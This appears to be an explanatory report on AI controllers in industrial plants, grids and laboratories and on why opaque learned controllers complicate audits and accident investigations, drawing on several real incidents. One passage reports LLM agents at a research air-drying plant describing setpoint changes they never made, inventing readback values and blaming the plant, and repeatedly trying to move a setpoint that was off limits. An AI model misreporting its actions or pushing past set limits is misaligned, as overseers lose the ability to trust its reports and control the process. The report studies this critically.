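# AI controllers that cannot explain their actions: audit, accident investigation and accountability in plants, grids and laboratories

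## What is an AI controller, and when can it not explain an action?

An AI controller is a system with learned behaviour whose outputs change a physical process. It may open a valve or start a compressor itself, or it may change the target that a simpler controller follows. AI controllers are part of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment in refineries, chemical plants, power grids and laboratories. Conventional controllers still handle most of the control in these places, and engineers' idea of what it means to explain a control action comes from them.

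### The control loop and the layers around it

The basic unit is the control loop. A sensor measures some property of the process, such as the temperature in a vessel. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint (the target value) and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the correction. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how loops can also be nested. For example, a slow temperature loop may set the target for coolant flow, and a faster flow loop then moves the valve. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

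A plant arranges these loops in layers. Sensors and valves, the field devices, are at the bottom. The local controllers above them are often programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged industrial computers that each run a machine or a few loops. A distributed control system (DCS) supervises the local controllers across the site and sends them setpoints, and control-room operators work through its screens. A database called the historian stores time-stamped readings and control actions. The safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, logic and valves, and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Designers traditionally kept the SIS physically and logically separate from everything else, though NIST notes that some modern ones exchange data with the control system.

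### Three ways to compute an action

Most loops at the bottom of this stack use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The controller takes the error e, the setpoint minus the measurement, and computes its output u from three terms:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Suppose a steam valve is heating a vessel to 150 °C. The sensor reads 146 °C and is rising by 0.1 °C per second, so e is 4 °C and de/dt is −0.1. Over the past several minutes the error has added up to 600 degree-seconds. With gains of Kp = 2, Ki = 0.05 and Kd = 10, the three terms are 8, 30 and −1, and the valve opens to 37%. An engineer can see from these terms that 30 points come from the time the vessel has spent below 150 °C and 8 from its being below 150 °C now, with one point taken off because it is already warming. If the sensor later turns out to have read two degrees low, the engineer can work out how far the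 valve should have opened. The first term drops from 8 to 4, and the second shrinks according to how long the fault lasted.

Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the formula with an optimisation problem. At each step the controller uses a model of the process to find the sequence of inputs with the lowest predicted cost that keeps the process inside its limits:

minimise Σ ℓ(xₖ, uₖ), subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ) and g(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ) ≤ 0

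Here x is the state of the process, u the input, d a forecast of outside disturbances, ℓ the cost, f the process model and g the limits. The controller applies only the first input, then solves the whole problem again at the next step. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse that starts cooling at 22 °C although its limit is 25 °C. It cools early because the forecast sunshine would otherwise take it to 28 °C three steps later, but this looks like a fault if judged by the present temperature alone. An engineer can test the explanation by solving the problem again without the cooling and checking whether the temperature exceeds the limit. For each hard limit, the solver also returns a multiplier, the amount the cost would fall if that limit were relaxed by one unit. The multiplier is zero for any limit that did not affect the solution.

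Refineries commonly run a version in which a linear program picks the most profitable targets, and engineers there call the multipliers shadow prices. *Explainable LP-MPC* (Siang and O'Connor, 2025) works through a small case in which two inputs push two measured variables to their limits. Relaxing the first variable's upper limit by one unit would cut the cost by about 56, because moving the first input would lower it by about 81 and the matching move of the second would raise it by about 25. So the objective and the active constraints explain the controller's action, including which valve it is using to meet which limit.

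That works on paper for two variables, but industrial controllers of this kind have tens to hundreds. A small shift in one operating limit can change which constraints bind, and so the whole strategy at the next cycle. Siang and O'Connor, one of whom works at a refinery, report that plant staff go through large static tables to answer questions like "why is the LP cutting feed rate?", and that operators who get no satisfactory answer may switch the controller off. Nothing in such a controller is learned in the sense used here. Someone with access to the optimization problem can find the reason for an action, but doing so can take a lot of work.

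A learned policy is a function a = π(s) that turns the observed state s into an action a. Reinforcement learning (RL) produces this function by trial and error. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward or penalty for each, and adjusts π to improve the total. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy reactor whose state is a temperature band and a concentration band. Choosing "high coolant" at medium temperature leads to low temperature with 90% probability and otherwise changes nothing. Training has to find the best action for every combination of temperature and concentration bands, not just one good sequence of actions.

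A real case shows what comes out. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a policy to run three 30 kW air compressors at a tool factory. They used a simulator fitted to plant measurements, and on a representative day of recorded demand the policy used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. Their reward is as plain as anything in MPC:

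R = −(C_energy + P_pressure + P_switching)

The terms are the electricity bill, a penalty for pressure above the reference value, and a penalty for switching the fixed-speed compressor too often. In one version the policy takes in seven numbers: the tank pressure, three forecasts of demand and the load on each compressor. It passes them through two layers of 128 artificial neurons each and a memory unit that can carry information from earlier steps. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a fixed curve. By a simple count, the two layers hold about 17,500 weights and constants, not counting the memory unit.

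Anyone with the file can redo every multiplication and arrive at the same compressor setpoints. But none of the 17,500 numbers is identifiable as the pressure limit, the electricity price or the forecast that decided the action. Unlike a PID gain, whose meaning an engineer defined, a single weight in the network has no meaning. The reward formula does not explain the action either, because it was used only in training and the running controller never evaluates it. An MPC controller calculates each action from its objective and limits. With a learned policy, an engineer knows what the training rewarded but has to guess whether a particular action served that end or is a mistake that training never corrected. Bezold and colleagues found that their policy stayed away from the pressure limits although nobody had programmed hard limits into it. That is reassuring as test behaviour, but an engineer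 cannot point to a line in the controller that produces it.

*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) also contrasts neural policies with predictive control. A neural policy's action gives no information about later decisions, and the policy does not treat constraints explicitly. The paper proposes having the network output an operating recipe and PID parameters instead of valve movements. An engineer can then trace each movement back to those parameters, and only the network's reasons for choosing them remain opaque. The opacity of a learned controller therefore depends partly on where in the control system its designers put the network.

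### Agents that write about their reasons

A newer kind of AI controller uses a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, to propose control actions. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes one such design. A monitoring agent checks sensor readings against the permitted range and calls an action agent when a reading falls outside it. A simulation tests the proposed action on a digital copy of the plant, and a validation agent checks the result against the limits. If the validation agent rejects the action, a reprompting agent rewrites the request and marks the violations. *From Detection to Action* (2026) proposes using LLM agents to help process plants recover from faults, in part because they do not need a large dataset for each task.

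These agents can write an explanation of what they are doing and why, which the compressor network cannot, but that explanation is another output of the same kind of network and may not report what determined the action. Researchers call the degree to which an explanation reports this its faithfulness. In a common test, they plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions using it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites results in which reasoning models mentioned using the hint in only 1–20% of cases, and a comparison of 12 open-weight models whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. None of these results come from industrial control, and written reasoning might be more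 faithful in a control task that takes several steps to work out than in a quiz question with a hint.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let LLM agents change setpoints on a working air-drying plant at their institute in Daejeon, South Korea. The agents controlled the plant reasonably well, bringing the temperature or humidity into its target band in 12 of 14 runs, but their accounts of what they had done were unreliable. In at least four runs, their text reported setpoint changes that had never happened. In one run, an agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while its text described five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. Twice, the agent retrieved the true, unchanged setpoint, and its text attributed the mismatch to the plant. With one model, 24–68% of the factual claims in a run lacked support, compared with 4–19% with another. All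 these results come from a handful of runs on a single plant.

### Where the opacity comes from

The compressor network is opaque because it is complex. A controller can also be opaque to the people at the site because its vendor keeps the details secret. The installed controller that Bezold and colleagues used for comparison was ordinary industrial control logic, but they could not describe it because its details are proprietary. Someone at the vendor could presumably account for every start and stop. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide for infrastructure owners, that secretive vendors can leave owners unaware of functions that open outside connections or alter engineering workflows.

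Retraining can also make an action hard to explain, because the controller that took it may no longer exist by the time of an investigation. Bloor and colleagues describe a scheme for bioprocesses that first trains a policy on an approximate model, then continues training it on the real plant so that it adapts. This helps performance, but an account of how the policy behaves may not hold after further training. Bezold and colleagues compared their finished policy with a copy saved after only five rounds of training. The most influential input appeared to be the load on one compressor in the early copy and the tank pressure in the finished one. A barely trained copy is an extreme case, and two successive updates of a mature controller would normally differ much less, but an investigator who examines the wrong version can still identify the wrong reason for an action. CISA also lists drift,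 where the model stays the same but the plant changes and no longer matches the training data.

These sources call for different remedies. A contract can lift secrecy, and an archive of old versions deals with retraining, but neither makes 17,500 weights readable.

### Explanation, transparency, traceability and accountability

People use the words explanation, transparency, traceability and accountability loosely, but a site can have any one of them without the others. CISA distinguishes an explanation, which gives the reason for one particular decision, from transparency, which concerns how the whole system was built and how it runs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct which configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and holds that accountability requires identifiable actors,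 some way to question them, and the possibility of consequences.

Official definitions do not always distinguish the terms. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) cites a NIST design principle that combines accountability and traceability under one heading, and a technical report that calls an element traceable to the degree that it "establishes its reason for existing". The paper objects that a traced record does not show whether the reason was good.

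Bezold and colleagues published their reward, network layout and training settings. This is a fair amount of transparency, but a shift engineer cannot learn from it why the second compressor started at a quarter past ten. The Daejeon plant had traceability without explanation. All 61 commands went through a separate safety layer, which logged them and refused 25. Joo and Kim could therefore establish exactly what had changed, even when an agent's own text was false. They could also see that agents had tried 11 times to move a chilled-water setpoint that was off limits. They suggest this happened because the plant knowledge supplied to the agents recommends adjusting that setpoint together with another. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference, since the log holds only the commands.

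The reverse also happens easily. A predictive controller may show the binding limit on the operator's screen while the site's historian stores only the resulting setpoint. The operator knows at the time why the feed rate fell, but six months later nobody can show the reason. Accountability can exist with nothing else in place, as when a site owner signs a contract to answer for all harm from a sealed controller that the owner cannot inspect. A site with perfect logs and faithful explanations may still lack accountability if the provider, the integrator and the site owner never settled who answers for what.

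Auditors and accident investigators need these things in different proportions. An auditor usually arrives when nothing has gone wrong and checks whether, over a whole period, the site tested the version it runs, approved each change, kept its logs and stayed inside its limits. Transparency and a sample of traceable actions provide much of the evidence for this, and the auditor can pass a controller without learning why it moved a valve on a given day. An investigator wants the causes of a single event, and so needs the exact version, the inputs in those seconds, and what the controller would have done if, for example, a sensor had read correctly. For the PID loop, a line of arithmetic was enough to work out the last of these. For a learned policy, the investigator can run the network again with the corrected reading, provided someone kept the right version and its inputs, and see whether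 the action changes. If it does, the sensor fault mattered. The rerun doesn't explain why training produced a policy that responds so badly to such a fault, which an investigator who wants to prevent the next accident also needs to know.

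## Where do AI controllers run plants, grids and laboratories, and with how much authority?

How much an investigator has to reconstruct after an accident depends on what the site let the AI do. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, distinguishes three levels of authority. At the lowest, the AI suggests a setpoint and an operator decides whether to use it. At the next, the AI enters the setpoint itself and a conventional controller moves the valve to meet it. At the highest, the AI sets the valve position directly. Only an AI at the two higher levels counts as a controller, because a suggestion has no effect unless an operator acts on it.

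Companies now use all three. Nearly everything published about these systems, including all the savings figures, comes from the companies that sell or use them.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

Yokogawa and its customer have published a lot about one column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to JSR when the project began and passed to ENEOS Materials in April 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. Rain or snow could upset the balance. Neither PID loops nor advanced process control (APC, the industry's term for model-based controllers such as MPC) had achieved this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every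 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article sponsored by Yokogawa.

The controller that replaced them uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an RL algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The algorithm is derived from a method for training robots. It can learn a control strategy in about 30 trials, according to Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan told the magazine that the algorithm's penalty grows as the process moves away from the desired outcome.

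Work began in August 2020. The engineers built a simulator of the plant, trained the policy on it, and checked the result against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. They then fed the policy live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that the team retrained the model if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's proposed valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The team then let the AI move the valves itself.

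The first continuous run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura said the AI model "was never the only safety barrier." Rule-based limits constrained it, and the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed active. Operators could stop the AI at any time and return to ordinary DCS control.

The operators were still uneasy. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking if it was OK to stop the AI. It was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. By Sakura's account, nobody took over manually, and the column made no off-spec product. The operators' doubts therefore seem to have been misplaced, but they had no way of knowing that at the time. An operator who can override a controller still has to judge whether an unexpected move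 is clever or faulty.

After a scheduled maintenance shutdown, the test continued for about a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. In March 2023 the two companies announced that the plant had formally adopted the system, which Yokogawa (2023) describes as the first formal adoption of RL for direct control of a plant. The reported saving was 40% less steam and CO2 than under manual control, but a footnote limits this to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the plant as a whole did not cut its steam use by 40%. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of a learned policy from the benefit of adjusting two valves together and more often than a person could. Manual control was a fair baseline because conventional automation had already failed on this column, but the result is little evidence of what RL would save on columns where MPC works.

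The published accounts also disagree about which model ran during that year. In the 2023 announcement, the companies say the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown, and they present this as evidence of robustness. In the customer story with the phone calls, Yokogawa describes a new version "with even higher stability" that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both could be true if the old model still worked and the engineers replaced it anyway. An investigator would need to find out which model was running before rerunning it.

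The equipment list for the 35-day test includes software that automatically saves process data, and a separate data logger for the operator's screen and inputs, so records of the valve positions and sensor readings probably exist. Yokogawa has not said whether the site stores the model version alongside each action, or how long it keeps the data. It lists "explainable operation" among the benefits of FKDPP but does not describe how the explanation works. At Yokkaichi, engineers seem to have judged explicability before deployment, when they decided whether to send the model back for training. That would have caught some strange behaviour, but it does not explain individual valve movements during operation.

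By 2026, Sakura had reported more than four years of routine operation. The plant's staff have also been building a newer model, which they hope will keep the level within about 2% of target instead of 5%. If it doesn't work, they plan to go back to the current model.

### From one column to a standard product

The AI at Yokkaichi was an addition to the plant's control system. Gopalakrishnan describes the usual arrangement, in which engineers train the model off site and install a small program that exchanges data with the DCS over OPC, a common industrial interface. On 19 November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system that includes AI functions as standard, according to its announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). An AI-written French news summary, Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026),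 adds that the learned policy runs as a block inside the field controller, which also executes the ordinary loops, and that operators monitor it on their usual screens as they would a PID loop.

This makes the AI easier to supervise, but its resemblance to a PID loop could mislead engineers, because a learned block has no separate terms that they can trace an action back through. The new version displays how much each variable contributed, but only for a separate function that estimates product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, so it doesn't make the valve movements easier to explain.

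Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, so the function could in principle reach many plants. But Gopalakrishnan estimates that a typical project takes one to two years, most of it spent making sure the controller is safe.

A larger deployment is running at Fadhili, a Saudi Aramco gas plant. Raw natural gas contains hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, which the plant removes by washing the gas with an amine solution. Steam then strips these acid gases from the amine so it can be reused. Several coordinated FKDPP agents now control this process directly. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the unit. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the plant initially used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed much less manual intervention.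 Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* gave the same figures in April 2026 and described the project as still under detailed evaluation.

Both articles mention that the agents use the existing plant's safety functions. Neither reports which valves or setpoints the agents may change, how often they act, who can override them or what the site logs. ENEOS has disclosed much more about two valves. The missing detail matters more at Fadhili, where several agents act on one unit, because an investigator would also have to work out whether an agent caused a disturbance or was reacting to another agent.

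### Refineries: new targets every few minutes

The American company Imubit sells neural-network controllers to refineries and chemical plants. Most work at the middle level of authority, sending targets to an existing advanced process control system where there is one, or writing setpoints directly to the distributed control system. According to Imubit's *AI Process Optimization for Refineries*, the controllers typically issue new setpoints every 2 to 10 minutes, deliberately slower than the control loops underneath so that those loops can settle.

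Imubit describes its limits in unusual detail. Its engineers train the network to stay within bounds on each variable it moves, and separate program logic then blocks any setpoint outside those bounds. An auditor can read that logic, which is ordinary code, but can only test the network's trained behavior case by case. The penalties in FKDPP's training also protect through trained behavior, while the rule-based limits at Yokkaichi are presumably separate program logic.

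If a variable drifts out of bounds while the controller is running, the controller moves it back at a limited rate, and disengages if this takes more steps than the user allows. It also disengages when a signal that the model depends on goes bad, which should catch a sensor that has failed outright but would probably miss one that reads a plausible two degrees low.

An investigator may need more than one moment's readings to rerun the controller after an incident. Tan (2026), who works for Imubit, explains in *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* that the company first trains a model of the process on years of plant history, then trains an RL agent on that model. The process model takes in one to two hours of recent data before each prediction. Tan also describes these models as "continuously learning". This may mean only that they receive fresh data, in which case one version could serve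 for months. But if their weights change during operation, the site would have to keep a long series of versions.

To explain its controller's behavior, Imubit offers "what-if" simulations, in which engineers change a condition and see how the model responds. These can show a control engineer what the controller tends to do, but they don't by themselves produce a record of why it took a particular action.

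Aramco has also developed its own RL method. Patel (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimization In Process Industry*, reports using it on a unit that separates natural gas liquids, a mixture of hydrocarbons such as propane and butane, into its components. The agent learned how production trades off against energy use, and how that trade-off shifts with the prices of products and utilities. The best action may therefore differ between two days with identical temperatures and pressures because the price of propane has changed. A historian that stores only physical measurements would miss part of the reason for the action. In the abstract, Patel calls for RL in industry to be "safe, fast learning and explainable", but does not describe the agent's limits or say whether the agent wrote setpoints by itself.

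### Advice that an operator can refuse

At Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals company, an AI system called COMPAS recommends how to run a plant, but the operator decides. It is used at plants in Marl and Antwerp, including one that extracts 1-butene from a mixture of similar hydrocarbons. As Evonik described it in November 2026, engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. The system uses current process data to find an efficient way to run the plant and shows its recommendation on a dashboard. Evonik reports about 6% less steam per unit of product and at least 8.8% less CO2 in the first applications.

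COMPAS is easier to check than a policy learned by trial and error because an engineer can run the original physics simulation on a doubtful recommendation. Keeping a person in charge makes it clearer, at least on paper, who took an action, but it can hide the AI's part in it. When an operator types in a recommended value, a DCS would ordinarily record a manual change, so an investigator won't see the AI's recommendation unless the site also stores it. The same would have been true of the six months at Yokkaichi when operators entered the AI's proposals by hand.

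Product names are a poor guide to how much authority an AI controller has. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* announces AI "agents", but they spot faults early and help staff resolve them. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) concerns a product for the petrochemicals company Borouge International. 中控技术 (2026), the Chinese control-system maker known in English as SUPCON, promotes its TPT model as moving Jingbo Petrochemical towards AI-driven autonomous operation. In either case, "autonomous" could mean that the AI moves valves, enters setpoints or runs routine tasks under supervision. An auditor would have to find out which of the plant's control points the software is allowed to write to.

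### Grids and laboratories

On a power grid it is harder to separate advice from control. When a person reads a forecast of tomorrow's wind output and decides which generators to run, the forecast is only advice. If an automatic dispatch program uses the same forecast to send new power targets to the generators, the forecast changes what the grid does without human review. A learned system that switches a line or sets a battery's output controls the grid directly.

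Emerson's recent products for the power sector are advisory. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) describes agents for power and water facilities that, according to the company, help operators resolve issues more quickly. These agents assist people inside a plant, so they are not evidence that learned systems send commands across a transmission network.

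In a laboratory, the AI may also choose which experiment to run. A Japanese craft brewery tried this cautiously. FKDPP used a simulation to devise a temperature schedule for fermenting a beer. The brewmaster reviewed the whole schedule, set each temperature by hand and checked aroma and taste along the way. Fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336, and the beer met all its quality criteria. The brewmaster could work this way because the ten-day plan was available in advance and short enough to read.

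LLM agents that decide as they go cannot be reviewed in that way. Gopalakrishnan told Control Global that Yokogawa's customers do not yet use generative AI for closed-loop control. Researchers have done so, for example at the air-drying plant in Daejeon, where a separate safety layer blocked the agents' unsafe commands. This kind of filter suits a plant with a known list of setpoints and a permitted range for each. In a chemistry laboratory where an AI chooses the reagents, the filter would need to check more than ranges, since two substances can each be within their limits and still react violently when mixed.

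### What is publicly known about accidents

None of these companies reports an accident caused by its learned controller. But most of their accounts are announcements, sales pages or conference talks, which are unlikely to mention accidents, so an investigator somewhere may have named such a controller as a cause.

ENEOS makes the most definite claim, reporting four years without "model-related problems". The company decides what counts as model-related, and it has not published how often operators stopped the AI or a safety limit overrode it. Even if the claim is accurate, four years on one column is a short record. If problems occurred at random at a steady rate, four years without one would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. The process accidents that engineers worry about are far rarer than that.

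A learned controller could also contribute to an accident without appearing in the report. Suppose it keeps a column close to a limit for weeks because that saves steam, and then a valve sticks. The investigators may well record, correctly, that a valve failed. They would have to examine the controller's behaviour over the preceding weeks to find out whether it had left too little margin, and they would need a reason to suspect it.

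## What does an accident investigation need that an opaque controller does not supply?

An accident investigation has to establish what happened, why it happened and how to prevent a repeat. Instruments, wreckage and video usually show much of what happened. To find out why, investigators have relied heavily on asking the people who made the decisions what they saw and what they were trying to do. Two chemical-plant accidents, both with people at the controls, show how much each kind of evidence contributes.

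### An operator who thought the cooling was too slow

A reactor burst at Mitsui Chemicals' Iwakuni-Ohtake works in western Japan at 2:15 a.m. on 22 April 2012. The explosion killed one employee, injured 25 people and damaged 999 houses. Mitsui appointed a committee of four outside experts, whose findings appear in the company's *レゾルシン製造施設 事故調査委員会 報告書* (2013).

The reactor held an organic peroxide, which gives off heat when it decomposes. That night, trouble in the steam supply led to an emergency shutdown. An interlock, an automatic function that puts equipment into a safe state and holds it there, stopped the reaction. Nitrogen flowed in and kept the liquid circulating, and the cooling switched to an emergency water supply. About an hour later, an operator judged that the reactor was cooling too slowly, released the interlock and went back to ordinary cooling. This also stopped the nitrogen.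 Without circulation, the coil in the lower part of the vessel cooled only the liquid around it, and the peroxide above began to decompose while the operator was watching the temperature at the coil.

The committee could reconstruct the physical events from instrument records and the wreckage. The temperature in the upper liquid began to rise abnormally about an hour and a half before the explosion. At 2:14:55 the pressure rose rapidly past the design limit of 0.8 MPa, which showed that the explosion started in this reactor. Investigators pieced the fragments together and traced the cracks back to two starting points. They ruled out bad material because the steel met its specification. From stress calculations and the broken manhole bolts, they estimated that the pressure at rupture was 8 MPa or more, at least ten times the design limit. Video footage showed vapour rising from the remains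 of the reactor from about 7:49, which helped them investigate a second explosion at 8:05.

None of this evidence shows why anyone released the interlock. A log of the release would look the same whether the operator had forgotten the nitrogen, thought it no longer mattered or did not know that the interlock controlled it. The committee found that the operator thought the cooling was too slow and did not notice that circulation had stopped. It could hardly have learned what the operator believed without asking. The remedy also depends on what the operator got wrong, because someone watching the wrong thermometer needs a better display or alarm, while someone who misjudges the cooling rate needs to know what rate to expect.

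### The wrong valve at Monaca

On 4 June 2025, a furnace exploded at the Shell Polymers Monaca plant in Pennsylvania, which makes ethylene, causing about $95 million in damage but no injuries. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) summarises the findings of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). Shell had isolated the furnace for cleaning by closing two valves between it and a tower that held flammable gas from other furnaces. While returning the furnace to service, a process control engineer who had never done the task before opened the wrong valve. With both valves open, gas flowed back into the furnace, where pilot flames were burning. The gas ignited about six minutes after the mistaken command, by which time an estimated 641 pounds (290 kg) had built up, according to *CSB Links Furnace Explosion to Valve Error and Inadequate Safeguards*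 (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026).

Control systems ordinarily log commands, valve movements and alarms. But the CSB's statement of the cause includes the word "inadvertent", which is a finding about intention. That finding rests partly on the screen the engineer used, where three valves had tags that differed only in the last digit. Bureaucracy Times' *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), a news site's summary of the same investigation, reports that the engineer wanted a valve near the bottom of the screen, but the display jumped back to the top when the engineer entered debug mode. It adds that the wrong valve's movement set off an alarm, which operators acknowledged because they were expecting a valve to open.

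An investigator with only the log would have seen an open command, an alarm, an acknowledgement and a second open command. The work plan would have suggested a slip. The investigator would probably have had to hear from someone that the display had jumped, or find out by trying the same steps at the same screen.

Some remedies don't depend on such details. The CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) recommends an engineered control that prevents backflow in every mode of operation, which would work whatever the next engineer has in mind. Leveson's analysis of an accident at Shell's Moerdijk works treats losses in general as the result of inadequately designed or enforced controls. Those controls include procedures and management as well as equipment. An investigator who takes this view can recommend a good deal without knowing anyone's reasons. The CSB would probably have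 recommended the engineered control even without knowing how the mistake came about, but it might have overlooked the screen.

The CSB's web page gives the time of the explosion as about 2:19 p.m., and gHale gives it as 2:21. A two-minute difference rarely matters much in a plant accident, but on a power grid the whole event can be over in less time.

### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel established the facts before turning to root causes. It published the facts in October 2025 and reported on the causes in March 2026.

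ENTSO-E's briefing *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence of events. At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 MW disconnected near Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW a second later. Many of these generators had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down, so each loss raised the voltage and made further disconnections more likely. By 12:33:21, the lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

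The panel had trouble getting the data behind this sequence. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, some information from Spanish entities was still missing when the factual report came out. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as admitting that it could not identify why some generators had tripped before the blackout, because their owners had no fault recordings. Other records existed, but their clocks did not agree closely enough to establish the order of events. With an error of two seconds, an investigator could put the 928 MW loss before the 727 MW loss and mistake an effect for a cause. Digital Substation adds that the grid had too few measuring units with a common clock, so the panel could not fully reconstruct the oscillations in the preceding minutes.

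The panel could still explain the blackout as a whole, because the physics of voltage is well understood and enough of the record survived. For example, it found that only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which lower voltage, was connected at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time. But the panel could not explain some individual trips. A generator's protection equipment normally follows written settings, yet one missing recording was enough to leave its action unexplained. A learned controller has no such settings to consult, so an investigator would depend even more on the recording. None of these accounts attributes the blackout to a learned controller.

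### What the logs settled in Tempe

The closest precedent for reconstructing a learned system's behaviour comes from a road accident. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software labelled each object its sensors detected, predicted where the object would go and planned the car's movements accordingly. In cars of this kind, the labelling is largely learned from examples.

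The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* includes a timeline of what the software made of the pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
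| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds there was no longer room. A rule then delayed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, another rule prevented full braking, because the car could no longer avoid the collision within its permitted braking limits. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

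The logs showed when the sensors had detected the woman and how the changing labels had led to a late reaction, but not why the system labelled a person with a bicycle as a vehicle at one moment and an unknown object at the next. A communication delay also left it unclear whether the car had begun to slow before the safety driver, the employee in the driver's seat, took the wheel.

This gap mattered less than it might have because engineers had written the rules that turned the unstable labels into a late reaction. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, without needing to know why the labels had been unstable. A controller like the compressor network has no labels or predicted paths between its inputs and setpoints for investigators to read.

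Uber also supplied much of the evidence. It gave the NTSB a summary of the data and a playback, and the chief of staff of its self-driving unit was a member of the NTSB's vehicle automation group. Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through a revised version of its software from September 2018. It reported that the new version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is useful evidence about prevention, but the new version included several changes at once, so the test can't show which of them made the difference.

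The safety driver's account was unreliable. She told the NTSB that she had been monitoring the system's interface and had not used her phones until after the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Video showed her looking down towards where she had put it. The board named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety culture contributing. The NTSB does not assign fault, and the ENTSO-E panel likewise left liability to national authorities. People may be wrong or dishonest, but they are useful to investigators because they can mention things that nobody had thought to look for. Investigators then check what they hear against the records.

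### A hypothetical incident on a distillation column

The following case and its numbers are hypothetical. Steam heats the bottom of a distillation column, and vapour rises to a condenser, which turns it back into liquid. Some of that liquid, the reflux, runs back down the column to improve the separation. If the steam produces vapour faster than the condenser can condense it, the pressure rises.

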